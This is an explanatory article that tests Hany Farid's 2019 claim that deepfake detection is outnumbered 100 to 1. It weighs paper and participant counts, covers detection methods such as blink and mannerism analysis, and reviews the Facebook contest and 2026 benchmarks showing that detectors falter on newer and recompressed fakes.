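# Hany Farid's claim that deepfake detection is outgunned

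## What did Farid mean by being outgunned 100 to 1?

Hany Farid is a computer scientist who works on digital forensics, the examination of digital media for physical, statistical or behavioural traces of manipulation. He joined Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1999. His work on fakes began around then, he told Pan, Bond and colleagues in *Unmasking Deep Fakes* (2024), when he pasted a friend's face onto a photograph of a tennis professional as a joke and found that he could write code to detect the splice. He moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019. *Hany Farid* (2013), a Dartmouth staff page last updated in July 2026, lists him as back at the college after seven years in California, and Bassett's *Dartmouth's Hany Farid Confronts the Rise of AI-Generated Fakes* (2026) still places him there in October.

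In June 2019 Farid told The Washington Post that people like him, who try to expose fake video, were "outgunned". He said that people working on the other side outnumbered them by 100 to 1.

### Deepfakes and how people make them

A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video made or altered with machine learning, usually to show a person doing or saying something they did not. The word comes from a Reddit user, u/deepfakes, who opened a forum in November 2017 for swapping the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. Reddit removed the forum three months later, according to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report by the Amsterdam detection company Deeptrace. Synthesis means making deepfakes and researching better ways to make them. Detection means trying to tell, from the file or live stream itself, whether it is synthetic or manipulated.

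In 2019 the most popular method of synthesis was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns a string of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives both the generator's pictures and real photographs, and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to make pictures that score higher. After many rounds the discriminator can do little better than guess, and the designers keep the generator. According to *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026), the Reddit user's face-swaps came instead from an autoencoder, a network that compresses a face into a short code and rebuilds a face from it.

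### One number, and an older complaint

Farid used the word "outgunned" before he gave a ratio. On 6 January 2019, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How fake-porn opponents are fighting back* quoted him as saying that the forensic specialists building detection systems were "still totally outgunned". The "still" suggests that he had thought so for some time. Farid, who was then at Dartmouth, told the reporter that someone asked him every day to look into a suspected deepfake.

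The ratio appeared five months later in a Post story about the coming presidential election, *Top AI researchers race to detect 'deepfake' videos* (Harwell, 2019). Farid said "We are outgunned" and put the ratio of "the number of people working on the video-synthesis side" to those on "the detector side" at 100 to 1. The story ran on 12 June, the day before a congressional hearing at which David Doermann, a former manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, made a similar remark.

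He seems to have used the figure once. Other newspapers reprinted the story (The Gazette in Iowa ran Harwell's piece the next day), and a search for the ratio leads back to that one interview, though it could have missed a talk or a broadcast. What Farid and his interviewers did repeat was the theme, and they measured it in other ways:

- Volume. RNZ (2019), New Zealand's public broadcaster, introduced him that August with the hundreds of hours of video that reach YouTube every minute. On a podcast that he recorded within a year of moving to Berkeley, Should This Exist?'s *The deepfake detective*, he added a billion uploads a day to Facebook.
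- Access. He told a reporter whose article the NZ Herald carried that anyone could now download the technology from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
- Speed. In an interview with Scientific American he described the trouble with blocking known abusive images: whoever made one "can make 100 more in the next 30 seconds". This hundred counts images, and has nothing to do with the ratio of 2019.
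- Quality. By July 2026 he was saying that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had built himself, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

Farid's settled view is that deepfake detection is outgunned, but the 100-to-1 figure comes from a single spoken remark. Anyone who cites it as his considered estimate gives it more weight than he did.

### Counting the two sides

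Taken literally, the ratio compares two groups of workers. A graduate student who writes software for dubbing films belongs to the larger group, even if they never deceive anyone. A fact-checker who debunks videos for a news agency, but doesn't work on detection tools, belongs to neither. The ratio doesn't measure how much money each side had or how many fakes were in circulation. Farid gave no source for it in the interview, and such a round figure looks like an insider's rough estimate.

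Nobody appears to have counted the people in either group. The nearest substitute is to count research papers, but the resulting ratio depends almost entirely on which papers are classed as synthesis.

The broadest count comes from Ajder and colleagues, who searched a large archive of preprints for papers that mention GANs in the title or abstract. They found 3 in 2014, 74 in 2016, 469 in 2017 and 932 in 2018, and projected 1,207 for 2019. By this count, Farid's ratio would imply about nine papers on detection in 2018.

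A ratio of 100 to 1 is more plausible than it sounds. Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025, of which 276 deal with fake video of public figures, and reports that the yearly number of these grew roughly thirtyfold from its 2017–18 level. No single year can have more than all 276, so the starting level cannot have been much above nine and was probably lower. The 932 papers on GANs would outnumber that by 100 to 1 or more.

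The comparison is unreliable, though, because Raza counted papers at major venues and widely cited preprints, while Deeptrace counted every preprint that mentioned GANs, which inflates the synthesis side. A paper on GANs may also have nothing to do with faces or video, since researchers used the same networks to sharpen photographs and fill in missing patches. The count also leaves out work on autoencoders, the networks behind the original face-swaps. Deeptrace offered the figures only as an indirect sign of how fast the technology was improving.

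Farid was wrong by a wide margin on the narrowest count, which includes only papers specifically about deepfakes. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), a survey, reports that the number of these papers had grown since 2017 from 3 to over 250. At 100 to 1, only two or three of those 250 would be about detection, which cannot be right. Harwell's article alone describes two detection methods, and by then DARPA was paying more than a dozen groups to work on media forensics. Le (2022), in *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media*, also shows a substantial rise in detection papers in the years up to 2021.

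A larger survey does not settle the matter. *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (Juefei-Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) covers 318 papers on generating fake faces, detecting them and evading detection. But its generation papers came mainly from those that detection papers had already cited, so it would have missed most generators that no detection researcher had yet tested. Including those generators would raise the ratio.

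Counting people instead of papers gives another ratio, about 45 to 1. Deeptrace found 20 online communities for making deepfakes, and the 13 that disclosed their size had 95,791 members in total, though some people will have joined more than one. Juefei-Xu and colleagues report that 2,114 people entered the detection contest that Facebook launched in December 2019. The ratio is a poor match for what Farid said, because joining a forum is not the same as working on synthesis, and the contest came half a year after the interview.

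So the ratio is about right if the synthesis side includes everyone who was improving image-generating networks, but far too high if it includes only people who wrote about deepfakes. Farid's phrase, "the video-synthesis side", describes a group somewhere between the two. It is much safer to say that more people worked on synthesis than on detection than to say how many more. Deeptrace's three totals for 2017 to 2019 add up to about 2,600 papers on GANs, roughly six times as many as all the detection papers that Raza found in nine years.

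### Why synthesis drew more people

Most people on the synthesis side had ordinary reasons for their work. Ohad Fried, who led a team that could change what a speaker appears to say by editing the transcript, told Harwell that the method could help low-budget film-makers and adapt videos for foreign audiences. Companies bought synthetic training videos during the pandemic because filming actors had become difficult and expensive. Phone apps put users' faces into film clips for fun. At the low end of the market, Deeptrace found websites selling custom deepfakes for as little as $2.99 and sellers offering voice cloning for $10 per 50 words.

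Detection had far fewer buyers. "There's no money to be made out of detecting these things," Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, said in the same article, and NYU reposted the line in *Top AI researchers race to detect 'deepfake' videos*. Much of the funding came from DARPA. Memon was exaggerating a little. Google and Microsoft paid for part of Farid's own research, a start-up called Amber was testing its detector with corporate clients, Deeptrace was a detection business, and Farid advised a company that verifies photographs. But these sums were small compared with what a film studio or an advertising platform might spend on better synthesis. By 2024 Farid was using money as his main explanation for why AI in general was dangerous. He told Pan and colleagues that it was capitalism that scared him, because companies were spending billions in the hope of making trillions.

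Prestige may also have favored generation over detection. Juefei-Xu and colleagues found that two-thirds of their generation papers had appeared at top conferences or in top journals, compared with only a small share of their detection papers, and they concluded that detection was progressing more slowly. Their method of collecting papers weakens this evidence, because a generator that detection researchers cite is likely to be well known, and well-known papers tend to come from top venues.

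### Does being outnumbered mean losing?

Farid stated the two ideas together, but the second does not follow from the first. The ratio of workers would be a reason to expect defeat if the hundred were all trying to beat the one, but by his later account they are not. He told Pan and colleagues that generative AI is meant to "fool your eye, not my computational algorithms", and a company that sells it generally gains nothing by defeating his detector. Its output can look perfect and still contain traces that software can measure.

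Juefei-Xu and colleagues disagree. They think anyone who builds a new generator will naturally want it to get past the latest detectors. They offer no evidence about what those researchers want, and their survey found only a small number of papers on evasion. Farid's reading seems better for commercial developers, although he stated part of it as a hope. It is less reassuring about people who set out to deceive, since they can use the tools that everybody else has built.

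Numbers also matter less when many people share the same tools. Deeptrace tracked the two best-maintained face-swapping programs on GitHub, one of which had about 20,000 "stars", the site's mark of approval. If thousands of hobbyists use the same program and it leaves a characteristic trace, an analyst who learns to recognise that trace can detect fakes made by any of them, at least until the next version. Farid has compared the contest to those over spam and malware, where each side keeps improving and the defenders have not had to match the attackers in number.

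Still, the larger side can make detection harder without meaning to. Early GANs produced faces smaller than 256 by 256 pixels, which were easy to recognise as fakes. In 2017 researchers found that they could reach 1,024 by 1,024 by training a GAN on tiny pictures first and adding layers step by step. Two years later a network called StyleGAN gave its users finer control over the faces, but it left typical blemishes in them. The designers of its successor, StyleGAN2, identified those blemishes and changed the architecture and the training to remove them. They wanted better pictures, but analysts who had relied on low resolution or on StyleGAN's blemishes lost a clue. This is the best argument for taking the headcount seriously, because visible flaws disappear sooner when more people are hunting for them, whatever their reasons.

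Detection research also concentrates on a few kinds of fake. Of the 389 detection papers that Raza could assign to a particular threat, 276 concern video of public figures and 111 concern audio, nearly all of it recorded in advance. One deals with fake intimate images that people make of classmates or acquaintances, one with fakes that spread through private messages, and none with catching a fake during a live call. Raza argues that this mismatch between research and threats now holds back practical defence more than any weakness in the detection models does. The keyword search found little from security conferences, so it may have missed some work on live calls. But if Raza is even roughly right, having a hundred times as many researchers work on the same public-figure videos would do little to help a family that gets a call from a cloned voice.

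## Why does he think detection cannot win on its own?

Most of Farid's case would stand even if the two sides were equal in number rather than 100 to 1. In *Creating, Using, Misusing, and Detecting Deep Fakes*, Farid (2022) expects that restoring trust in online media will take both detection and provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from. He argues there and in interviews that fakers fix the flaws researchers publish, platforms take in too much material, careful analysis is slow, and a correct verdict may persuade nobody.

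### Fakers repair published clues

In 2018 Siwei Lyu's group at the University at Albany built a detector that relied on how rarely people in deepfakes blinked. Li, Chang and Lyu (2018), in *In Ictu Oculi*, attributed this flaw to face-swapping programs learning from photographs of their targets, few of which show closed eyes. They estimated that a camera would catch someone mid-blink about 7.5% of the time, and people rarely post those photos.

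Their detector finds the face in each frame, straightens it, crops out the eyes and passes the crops to a neural network, which judges whether the eyes are open or closed, taking the preceding frames into account. On ten real test videos, it scored 0.99 at recognising closed eyes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. For detecting deepfakes, Li and colleagues claimed only "promising performance". Blink rate was a strong clue. Farid gives an average of 34 blinks a minute in real interview-style videos and 3.4 in deepfakes, so half a minute of footage should contain about 17 blinks if it is real and about two if it is fake.

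Li and colleagues warned that a skilled forger could add realistic blinking. Two weeks later, according to Harwell, Lyu received an email from a deepfake maker who said they had done it. One email proves little, but Farid and his co-authors wrote in 2019 that the next generation of synthesis software did include blinking, which made the detector less effective. Forgers can learn from a published clue what they need to fix, and in this case the fix may have needed little more than pictures of people with their eyes shut.

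A clue still has some use after deepfake makers learn to remove it. Farid says the higher-quality deepfakes stopped showing this flaw, so the old test might still catch someone using old software. Other clues may be much harder to remove than a missing blink, and Farid looked for one.

### A model of one person's mannerisms

*Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2019) is based on the idea that people move their faces and heads in characteristic ways when they talk. Farid's favourite example, which he played for *Should This Exist?*, was Barack Obama opening his weekly address. Obama tilted his head up as he said "Hi, everybody", then pursed his lips while lowering it. An impersonator whose face drives a deepfake is unlikely to reproduce many such habits. A lip-sync fake, which changes only the mouth, keeps the real head movements but breaks their connection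 with the lips.

The team built a separate model for each politician:

1. Tracking software measures 16 facial movements in every frame, such as a raised eyebrow or a tightened lip. (It can also measure blinking, but the team found that blinks did little to tell people apart.)
2. The team adds two head rotations, the width of the mouth and the gap between the lips, which makes 20 measurements.
3. For each ten-second clip, the program calculates how closely every pair of measurements rises and falls together. Twenty measurements make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so each clip becomes a list of 190 correlations.
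4. A classifier learns from real clips what one person's lists look like. It gives a new clip a positive score if the list fits and a negative score, meaning fake, if it does not.

The team took the last step in response to the arms race. The classifier learns the person's habits from authentic footage, so the team did not need a large collection of fakes, which would soon have become outdated.

They made models of Obama, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren, using downloaded video that ranged from 4.4 hours for Warren to 18.9 for Obama. They kept only segments where the politician was speaking, alone on screen, to a fairly steady camera. They tested each model on real clips they had held back, clips of 1,004 other people, comedians impersonating the politician, and deepfakes that put the politician's face on those comedians. For Obama, they also tested lip-sync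 fakes and "puppet-master" fakes, in which a performer controls the whole head.

The results use AUC, the probability that the model scores a random real clip higher than a random impostor. The review copy of *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019) reports an average of 0.93 for ten-second clips of Obama and 0.98 for longer segments. The other four politicians' averages ranged from 0.92 to 0.98 on the short clips. A refined version of the Obama model also stayed accurate when the team compressed the videos heavily, as social media sites do. A rival detector that looked for pixel traces fell from 0.84 to 0.71 on face-swaps after the same compression, and did no better than chance on lip-sync fakes.

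These averages overstate how usable the method was. The first version scored only 0.83 on lip-sync fakes of Obama. With the threshold set to let through just 1% of those fakes, it wrongly rejected 70% of real ten-second clips. The team raised the score to 0.95 by keeping the 29 most useful correlations. But they chose these partly by testing on samples of the same kinds of fake, which gave up some of the benefit of learning from real footage.

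Setting mattered even more, because the Obama model was trained on formal addresses to the camera. In interviews where he looked at the interviewer, or paused and looked down, its AUC fell to 0.61 on short clips and 0.66 on segments, not far above guessing. Retraining with interviews included raised the scores to 0.82 and 0.87. Protecting a politician well therefore requires hours of footage from several kinds of occasion.

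Sam Gregory of the human-rights group Witness objected at the time that Farid's method would protect top leaders but not local politicians or journalists. Farid agrees, writing in his 2022 review that building a model for each person is practical for a few world leaders but "otherwise impractical". Estimates of the footage needed for each model range from several hours in *Watch Those Words* (2021) to about one hour in *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024). Even an hour of someone talking to a steady camera is more than most private people have online.

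Later versions improved the method without removing this limit. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior* (Agarwal, El-Gaaly and colleagues, 2020) combined face recognition with analysis of mannerisms. This suits face-swaps because the face resembles one person while the movements come from another. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) added 12 measures of gesture, such as the height of each wrist, to the 20 measures of the face and head.

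In 2022, Farid thought mannerisms would be harder for deepfakes to get right than blinking, "for now at least", because synthesis software made one frame or a few frames at a time, while a mannerism unfolds over 150 to 300 frames. A generator that produced a whole clip at once could learn a person's mannerisms along with their face. In 2026, Farid said deepfakes could evade some of his own tools, but it is unclear whether those include his mannerism models.

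### Publishing the method but not the code

Farid and his colleagues publish their methods, but he told Should This Exist? that they withhold the code and data for fear of helping people make better fakes. He calls this "semi-transparency". He planned to offer the detector through a closed website, where approved journalists could upload a video and get an estimate of how likely it was to be authentic.

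Releasing a detector's code is riskier than publishing a paper about it, because someone who has the code can run a fake through it, see the score, and keep adjusting the fake until it passes. With only the paper, they would have to build a detector first. However, the team did promise, in the review copy of the 2019 paper, to release all the synthetic videos.

Withholding code probably only delays attackers. Lyu's correspondent only needed to know that deepfakes didn't blink. Farid's own work with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini is also evidence against relying on secrecy. In 2020 they made invisible changes to synthetic images to fool two image detectors. Their changes lowered a detector's AUC from 0.95 to about 0.1 when they had full access to its internal settings, and to about 0.2, still much worse than guessing, when they had no access. A model of mannerisms may be harder to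 attack this way because it ignores fine detail in the pixels. But secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to test a tool, and somebody has to decide which journalists get access.

### A billion uploads a day

Even if nobody ever found a way around the detector, it would still have to check the billion daily uploads to Facebook that Farid cited. The table shows what would happen under two assumptions about how many uploads are fake, also assuming that the detector is right 99% of the time on both real and fake items.

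| | If 1 in 10,000 is fake | If half are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes a day | 100,000 | 500 million |
| Fakes caught | 99,000 | 495 million |
| Fakes missed | 1,000 | 5 million |
| Real items wrongly flagged | 9,999,000 | 5 million |
| Flags that are correct | about 1% | 99% |

When fakes are rare, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of real posts will flag far more real posts than fakes, because there are so many real ones. About 99 of every 100 people whose posts it flagged would have done nothing wrong. When fakes are common, its flags are reliable, but it misses 5 million fakes a day.

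The second assumption resembles Farid's estimate. In October 2026, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported that he thought half of the content widely viewed on the internet was fake. His estimate covers what large numbers of people see rather than everything people upload, so it doesn't show which column is closer to Facebook's situation.

A 99% success rate is also generous. Farid's 2022 review describes video detectors that caught between 70% and 95% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of real faces. At that 5% rate, the first column would have about 50 million false alarms a day.

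A platform could send every flagged item to a second detector. If that detector were also right 99% of the time, and made its mistakes independently, the false alarms would drop from ten million to about 100,000, and roughly half of the remaining flags would be correct. But two detectors that learned from similar examples will probably make many of the same mistakes. Human review would be more reliable but much slower. Farid told Should This Exist? that his team would spend three hours on one image. At that pace, reviewing a day's flags in the first column would take about 3.8 million people working eight hours each. Ordinary moderators would be faster but less thorough.

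The platform could instead check only posts that are spreading fast. This seems the most sensible use of an imperfect detector, but the check would begin after many people had already seen the fake.

### What is left after twenty minutes

*Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (PYMNTS, June 2026) summarised a New York Times profile in which Farid told a class at Berkeley that he was still confident in his abilities, but that each investigation took time. The average social media post, he said, had a half-life of under 90 seconds. "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over," he told the students.

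The two figures are consistent if attention decays exponentially, halving every 90 seconds. The share of attention still to come after *t* seconds is then (1/2)^(*t*/90). Twenty minutes is 1,200 seconds, or 13.3 half-lives, which leaves about 0.01%. A warning label added then would reach almost none of the post's viewers.

The same formula gives absurd answers for longer periods because it assumes that all posts fade at one constant rate. After a three-hour analysis, less than one part in 10^36 of the attention would remain, so no post would have a viewer the next morning. In reality, most posts disappear almost at once, which pulls down the average, while a few circulate for days, and every repost or news report can bring new attention. A fake with a half-life of six hours would still have 96% of its attention to come after 20 minutes, and 71% after three hours. The fakes that do the most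 damage are likely to be among the long-lived ones, so the 90-second figure understates how useful a slow analysis would be. Farid's other point, that people may already have accepted the fake as fact by the time he finishes, does not depend on the formula.

Automatic detectors take much less than three hours, so a platform could run one before a post appears. But it would then have to check every post, and the detector would flag some real ones as fake.

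A warning can sometimes come before the fake. Early in the Russian invasion of 2022, President Zelenskyy told the world to expect a deepfake of him surrendering. One appeared a few weeks later and fooled few people for long, which Farid attributes to the warning and the crude picture and sound. Such a warning works if the victim can guess what the fake will show. Courts also have more time than social media users. Farid recalled having weeks or months to examine evidence for a trial, so his argument about speed applies to viral posts and not to forensic work in general.

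### When a correct verdict changes nothing

"Everybody knows it's a fake video. But they watch it," Lyu told Harwell. He thought fakes could shift people's view of a politician even when nobody was fooled.

Deepfake detection may also miss videos that mislead without using AI. In 2019 more than 3 million people viewed a video in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seemed to slur her words. Somebody had slowed the real footage by 25%. A tool built to find machine-made faces could correctly report that it had found none, and viewers still wouldn't know the footage had been altered. Researchers told Harwell that real footage with a false caption was perhaps a bigger problem than sophisticated fakes. In his review, Farid also attributes most visual disinformation up to 2022 to simple edits and mislabelled pictures.

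The opposite problem is that people refuse to believe real footage. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a wrongdoer gains by dismissing genuine footage as a deepfake. In 2016 Trump apologised for remarks on the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which he boasted of assaulting women, but a year later he claimed the recording was fake. Doubt can do harm even when nobody has settled what is real. In Gabon in 2018, opponents of President Ali Bongo, who had long been out of sight, called a video of him a deepfake. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later, and observers cited the video as a trigger.

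Farid's review describes an experiment by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow which suggests that warnings can make this worse. Telling people about deepfakes did not help them spot any, but made them more willing to dismiss real videos. Public warnings like Farid's may therefore have the same effect. More encouragingly, the review also describes an experiment in which Groh and colleagues asked people whether short political statements really came from Joe Biden or Trump. People judged more accurately from video than from a transcript, even though they could not reliably see when a video was manipulated. They may have relied on what they already knew about the two men, which would help less with a stranger.

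Detection can help counter a false denial when an expert examines the footage and vouches for it, provided the audience trusts the expert. But a trace of manipulation is good evidence that a video is fake, while finding none is weaker evidence that it is real, because the faker may have been careful. A detector's mistakes can also help a liar. At the strict threshold described earlier, the first Obama model would have rejected 70% of genuine short clips, and a politician embarrassed by a real clip could publish such a result as proof of innocence. Provenance recorded by the camera would answer a false denial more directly.

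### Keeping convincing fakes out of amateurs' hands

Farid told Should This Exist? that the goal was to take the creation of sophisticated deepfakes "out of the hands of the amateurs". He never promised to stop deepfakes altogether. He was worried about "a bunch of teenagers in Macedonia" disrupting a US election. Matt Turek, who ran DARPA's media forensics programme, similarly told Harwell he hoped strong detection would make faking so demanding that groups with limited resources would decide it wasn't worth the risk.

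Farid can pursue this goal and still think detection cannot win. Winning would mean catching nearly every convincing fake, including those made by governments and film studios that have the money to fix each telltale flaw. Making fakes harder to produce requires much less. If a fake has to match a politician's voice, lip movements and characteristic head movements all at once, a well-funded team may still manage it, but a teenager with a downloaded program may not.

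The first person to add blinking may need skill, but once a free program includes the fix, everyone who downloads the program has it. Making convincing fakes harder for amateurs therefore depends on finding clues that are hard to fix in software, or on finding new clues faster than programmers remove the old ones. At the Berkeley lecture in 2026, one of Farid's students said that making deepfakes was "easy, cheap, fast and reliable", while detecting them was "costly and difficult".

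## How has detection fared since 2019?

Six months after Farid's remark, Facebook launched a public contest for deepfake detectors. Facebook later said it wanted to give researchers a stronger incentive to work on the problem.

### The 65% score in Facebook's contest

*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes 128,154 clips made from footage of 3,426 paid actors. About 104,500 of the clips were fakes. The team made them with eight methods, but mostly with an autoencoder, because hobbyists' programs worked that way. Facebook withheld two test sets from the entrants. One had 4,000 videos and was used to score a public leaderboard. The other had 10,000 videos, including deepfakes that had circulated online, and stayed private until the end.

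More than 2,000 people entered the Deepfake Detection Challenge and submitted 35,000 models, according to Engadget. Several models scored above 82% on the public set, Fortune (2020) reported. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, scored 65.18% on the private set, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). The 82% was probably another entrant's score, since the contest's site implies that Seferbekov did not lead the public leaderboard. The site shows that the next four finishers had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on it.

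The 65.18% that Facebook called an accuracy is probably the log loss of Seferbekov's model turned back into a probability, not the share of videos it got right. The contest ranked models by log loss, which is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer for each video, averaging the logarithms and dropping the minus sign. Seferbekov's log loss was 0.42798, and *e*^−0.42798 is 0.6518, which matches Facebook's figure to four digits. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 65.18% on every video would have got the same score without making a mistake. People often cite the result as proof that the best detector was wrong a third of the time, but the detector may have done better than that. The fall from 82% to 65% still shows that the models did worse on unfamiliar fakes, provided Facebook calculated both figures in the same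 way.

### Fakes that people actually posted

A better test of Farid's forecast came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site where journalists, and later the public, could submit suspicious files. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024. The files came from 88 websites. Seven people labelled them, mainly by tracing each file to its original source and looking for signs of AI.

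Freely available detectors did little better than guesswork. Chandra and colleagues report that average AUC fell by 48% for audio and 45% for images compared with the older test sets. They give 50% for video, though the scores for their three video detectors imply about 41%. Commercial detectors did better, and the best correctly classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio clips. The audio figure is too high, because the labellers sometimes relied on commercial detectors to decide that a clip was fake.

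Chandra and colleagues think human analysts would get at least 90% right, but they inferred this from how rarely their own labellers disagreed, without testing any analysts. Those labellers could search the web for the original footage, which the detectors could not do. The collection is also harder than a typical day's uploads, because people tended to submit files they couldn't judge for themselves.

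### Newer generators and reposted videos

Three benchmarks from the second half of 2026 use much newer fakes. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine video generators the first frame of real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies, and had them generate what happened next. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven generators to make clips of one person speaking to a camera, an interviewer or an audience. The table compares how detectors did on older test sets and on the new fakes.

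| Benchmark | Video detectors | AUC on older sets | AUC on new fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | 3 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 |
| Liang and colleagues | 7 | 0.68–0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
| Shykula and colleagues | 9 | 0.76–0.94 | 0.44–0.70 |

On clips from Grok Imagine, one of the commercial generators that Shykula and colleagues tested, a detector called Effort scored 0.14, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Given a real video and a fake one, it would have rated the fake as more authentic about 86% of the time.

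The third benchmark tests how reposting videos affects detection. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), Liu, Luan and colleagues imitated the compression that six platforms, including TikTok and WhatsApp, apply to uploads, and put each of 10,000 videos through between one and 20 rounds of it. They then set the thresholds of 18 detectors so that each would wrongly flag only 1% of real videos. The best detector caught 14% of the fakes. Most caught between 1% and 4%, while flagging videos at random at the same rate would have caught 1%.

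Compression caused much of the decline. The detector that caught 14% relies on fine traces in the pixels, and in a separate experiment its AUC fell from 0.93 to about 0.5 within five rounds of compression. When Liang and colleagues simulated sharing on social media, the proportion of fakes caught by detectors based on language models that can also interpret video fell from 46% to 1.4%. Ordinary sharing can therefore defeat detectors even if nobody is trying to and synthesis never improves again. Farid's mannerism model for Obama, which doesn't rely on fine traces, was less affected.

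These results call for caution because anyone who builds a benchmark has a reason to make it hard, and Liu and colleagues chose low-resolution footage partly because it hides flaws. The three teams also tested research detectors and general-purpose AI models, not commercial detection products. NIST, the US standards agency, could provide a more neutral test. Its *GenAI* programme has announced a deepfake evaluation for 2026, with synthetic faces and deliberate attempts to fool the detectors, but the programme's page gives no results yet.

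### How much retraining recovers

Part of the fall comes from outdated training data, which is easier to fix than a missing clue. The nine detectors in DF26 date from 2025 and 2026, but their designers trained them all on a 2019 collection of face manipulations. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best one on clips from a single new generator, Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and it reached at least 0.93 on three commercial generators absent from its training data, though it did no better on a fourth, Kling 3.0. Nobody could have known in advance which generator would help, and when the team retrained the detector on LTX 2.3 instead, its average fell to 0.72.

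The start-up BitMind continually retrains its detectors using the results of a contest that pays some participants to produce new fakes and others to catch them. Miyachi and Uys, who work at BitMind, report in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) that newer versions did better on fakes from unfamiliar generators, with the AUC for video rising from 0.86 to 0.94. On the TrueMedia.org videos, whose fakes date from 2024, their April 2026 version scored 0.82. That was slightly better than the 0.79 scored by the best commercial detector that Chandra and colleagues had tested, which was 16 months older.

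Miyachi and Uys also report that their detector caught only 24% of the fakes when they allowed it to flag 1% of real videos by mistake. For a platform that checks every video, this figure matters much more than the AUC. The assumption in the previous section's table, that a detector could catch 99% of fakes with the same rate of false alarms, was far too optimistic.

### People are not much help

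According to PYMNTS, Farid's own studies have found that most people can no longer tell real photographs, videos or voice recordings from AI-made ones. The 2026 benchmark results are mostly consistent with this.

Shykula and colleagues showed volunteers, mostly students, 30 silent five-second clips without telling them how many were fake. The volunteers recognised 70% of the fakes from DeepSpeak v2, a collection that Farid helped to build, but only 53% of the new fakes. The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates this result. The volunteers called 24% of the real clips fake, so they were still more than twice as likely to suspect a new fake as a real clip. Sound and context might have helped them do better. But nobody asks people scrolling through a feed to look for fakes.

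The subtitle is accurate for one type of clip. When LTX 2.3 started from the first frame of a real video, volunteers called its fakes fake 25% of the time, almost exactly as often as they called real footage fake. Yet three detectors scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on the same clips. Farid had argued that generative AI is meant to fool the eye and not his algorithms, and he was right about these clips. But people also caught 77% of the Grok Imagine clips that the detector Effort scored as more likely to be real than real ones. A person and a detector working together might therefore catch fakes that either would miss alone.

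Liang and colleagues are less hopeful about this. They picked out 633 fakes that all five of their reviewers had taken for real, and the seven detectors averaged 0.475 on them. However, those detectors were close to guessing on the whole collection, so this doesn't show that fakes that fool people are especially hard for software to detect. The reviewers recognised 69% of fakes from open-source generators and 53% from commercial ones. They recognised 41% of those from Seedance 2.0.

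Liu and colleagues asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to judge whether 22 clips were real or fake. Overall, the participants were right 55% of the time, and the specialists did no better than the students.

### Farid's eyes and his instruments

By the summer of 2026, Farid was saying that he, too, couldn't tell real media from fake. The New York Times profile of 14 June reported that he had begun to fail his own tests, and PYMNTS quotes him as saying "I feel like I'm going blind." In an interview carried by Iowa Public Radio in July, he said he didn't trust his own eyes.

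He still trusts careful measurement. Kupferschmidt (2026), in *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back*, describes him checking shadows, reflections and other physical details. Longreads (2026) traces this approach to a forged photograph from the 2004 US election that put John Kerry beside the actress Jane Fonda. If you draw a line in a photo from a point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it, and do the same for other shadows cast by the same light, the lines should all meet at one place. People are poor at noticing by eye when they don't, but anyone can check with a ruler.

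Farid can therefore consistently distrust his eyes and trust his analysis. It is harder to say whether the analysis deserves his confidence, because the benchmarks measured software and people making quick judgements, not an expert with three hours to work. Kupferschmidt writes that AI fakes increasingly challenge these methods too. A generator that learned to render shadows correctly would remove that clue, as earlier programs did when they learned to reproduce blinking.

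### Why he expects live calls to come first

In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid predicted that reliable detection will arrive for live video calls before it arrives for files. Someone faking a file can work on it all day and release only the best version, while someone impersonating a colleague on Zoom has to produce every frame immediately and can't take back a bad one. A detector can also use many frames before giving a result. Farid said five seconds of video contains hundreds of frames (150 at the common rate of 30 a second).

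According to DF26, Wan 2.2 took about 33 minutes to make a five-second clip on one of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, roughly 400 times too slow for a live call. HunyuanVideo 1.5 took 12 minutes and LTX 2.3 took three. A live impostor must therefore use a lighter program, such as a face-swapper, which may leave more traces.

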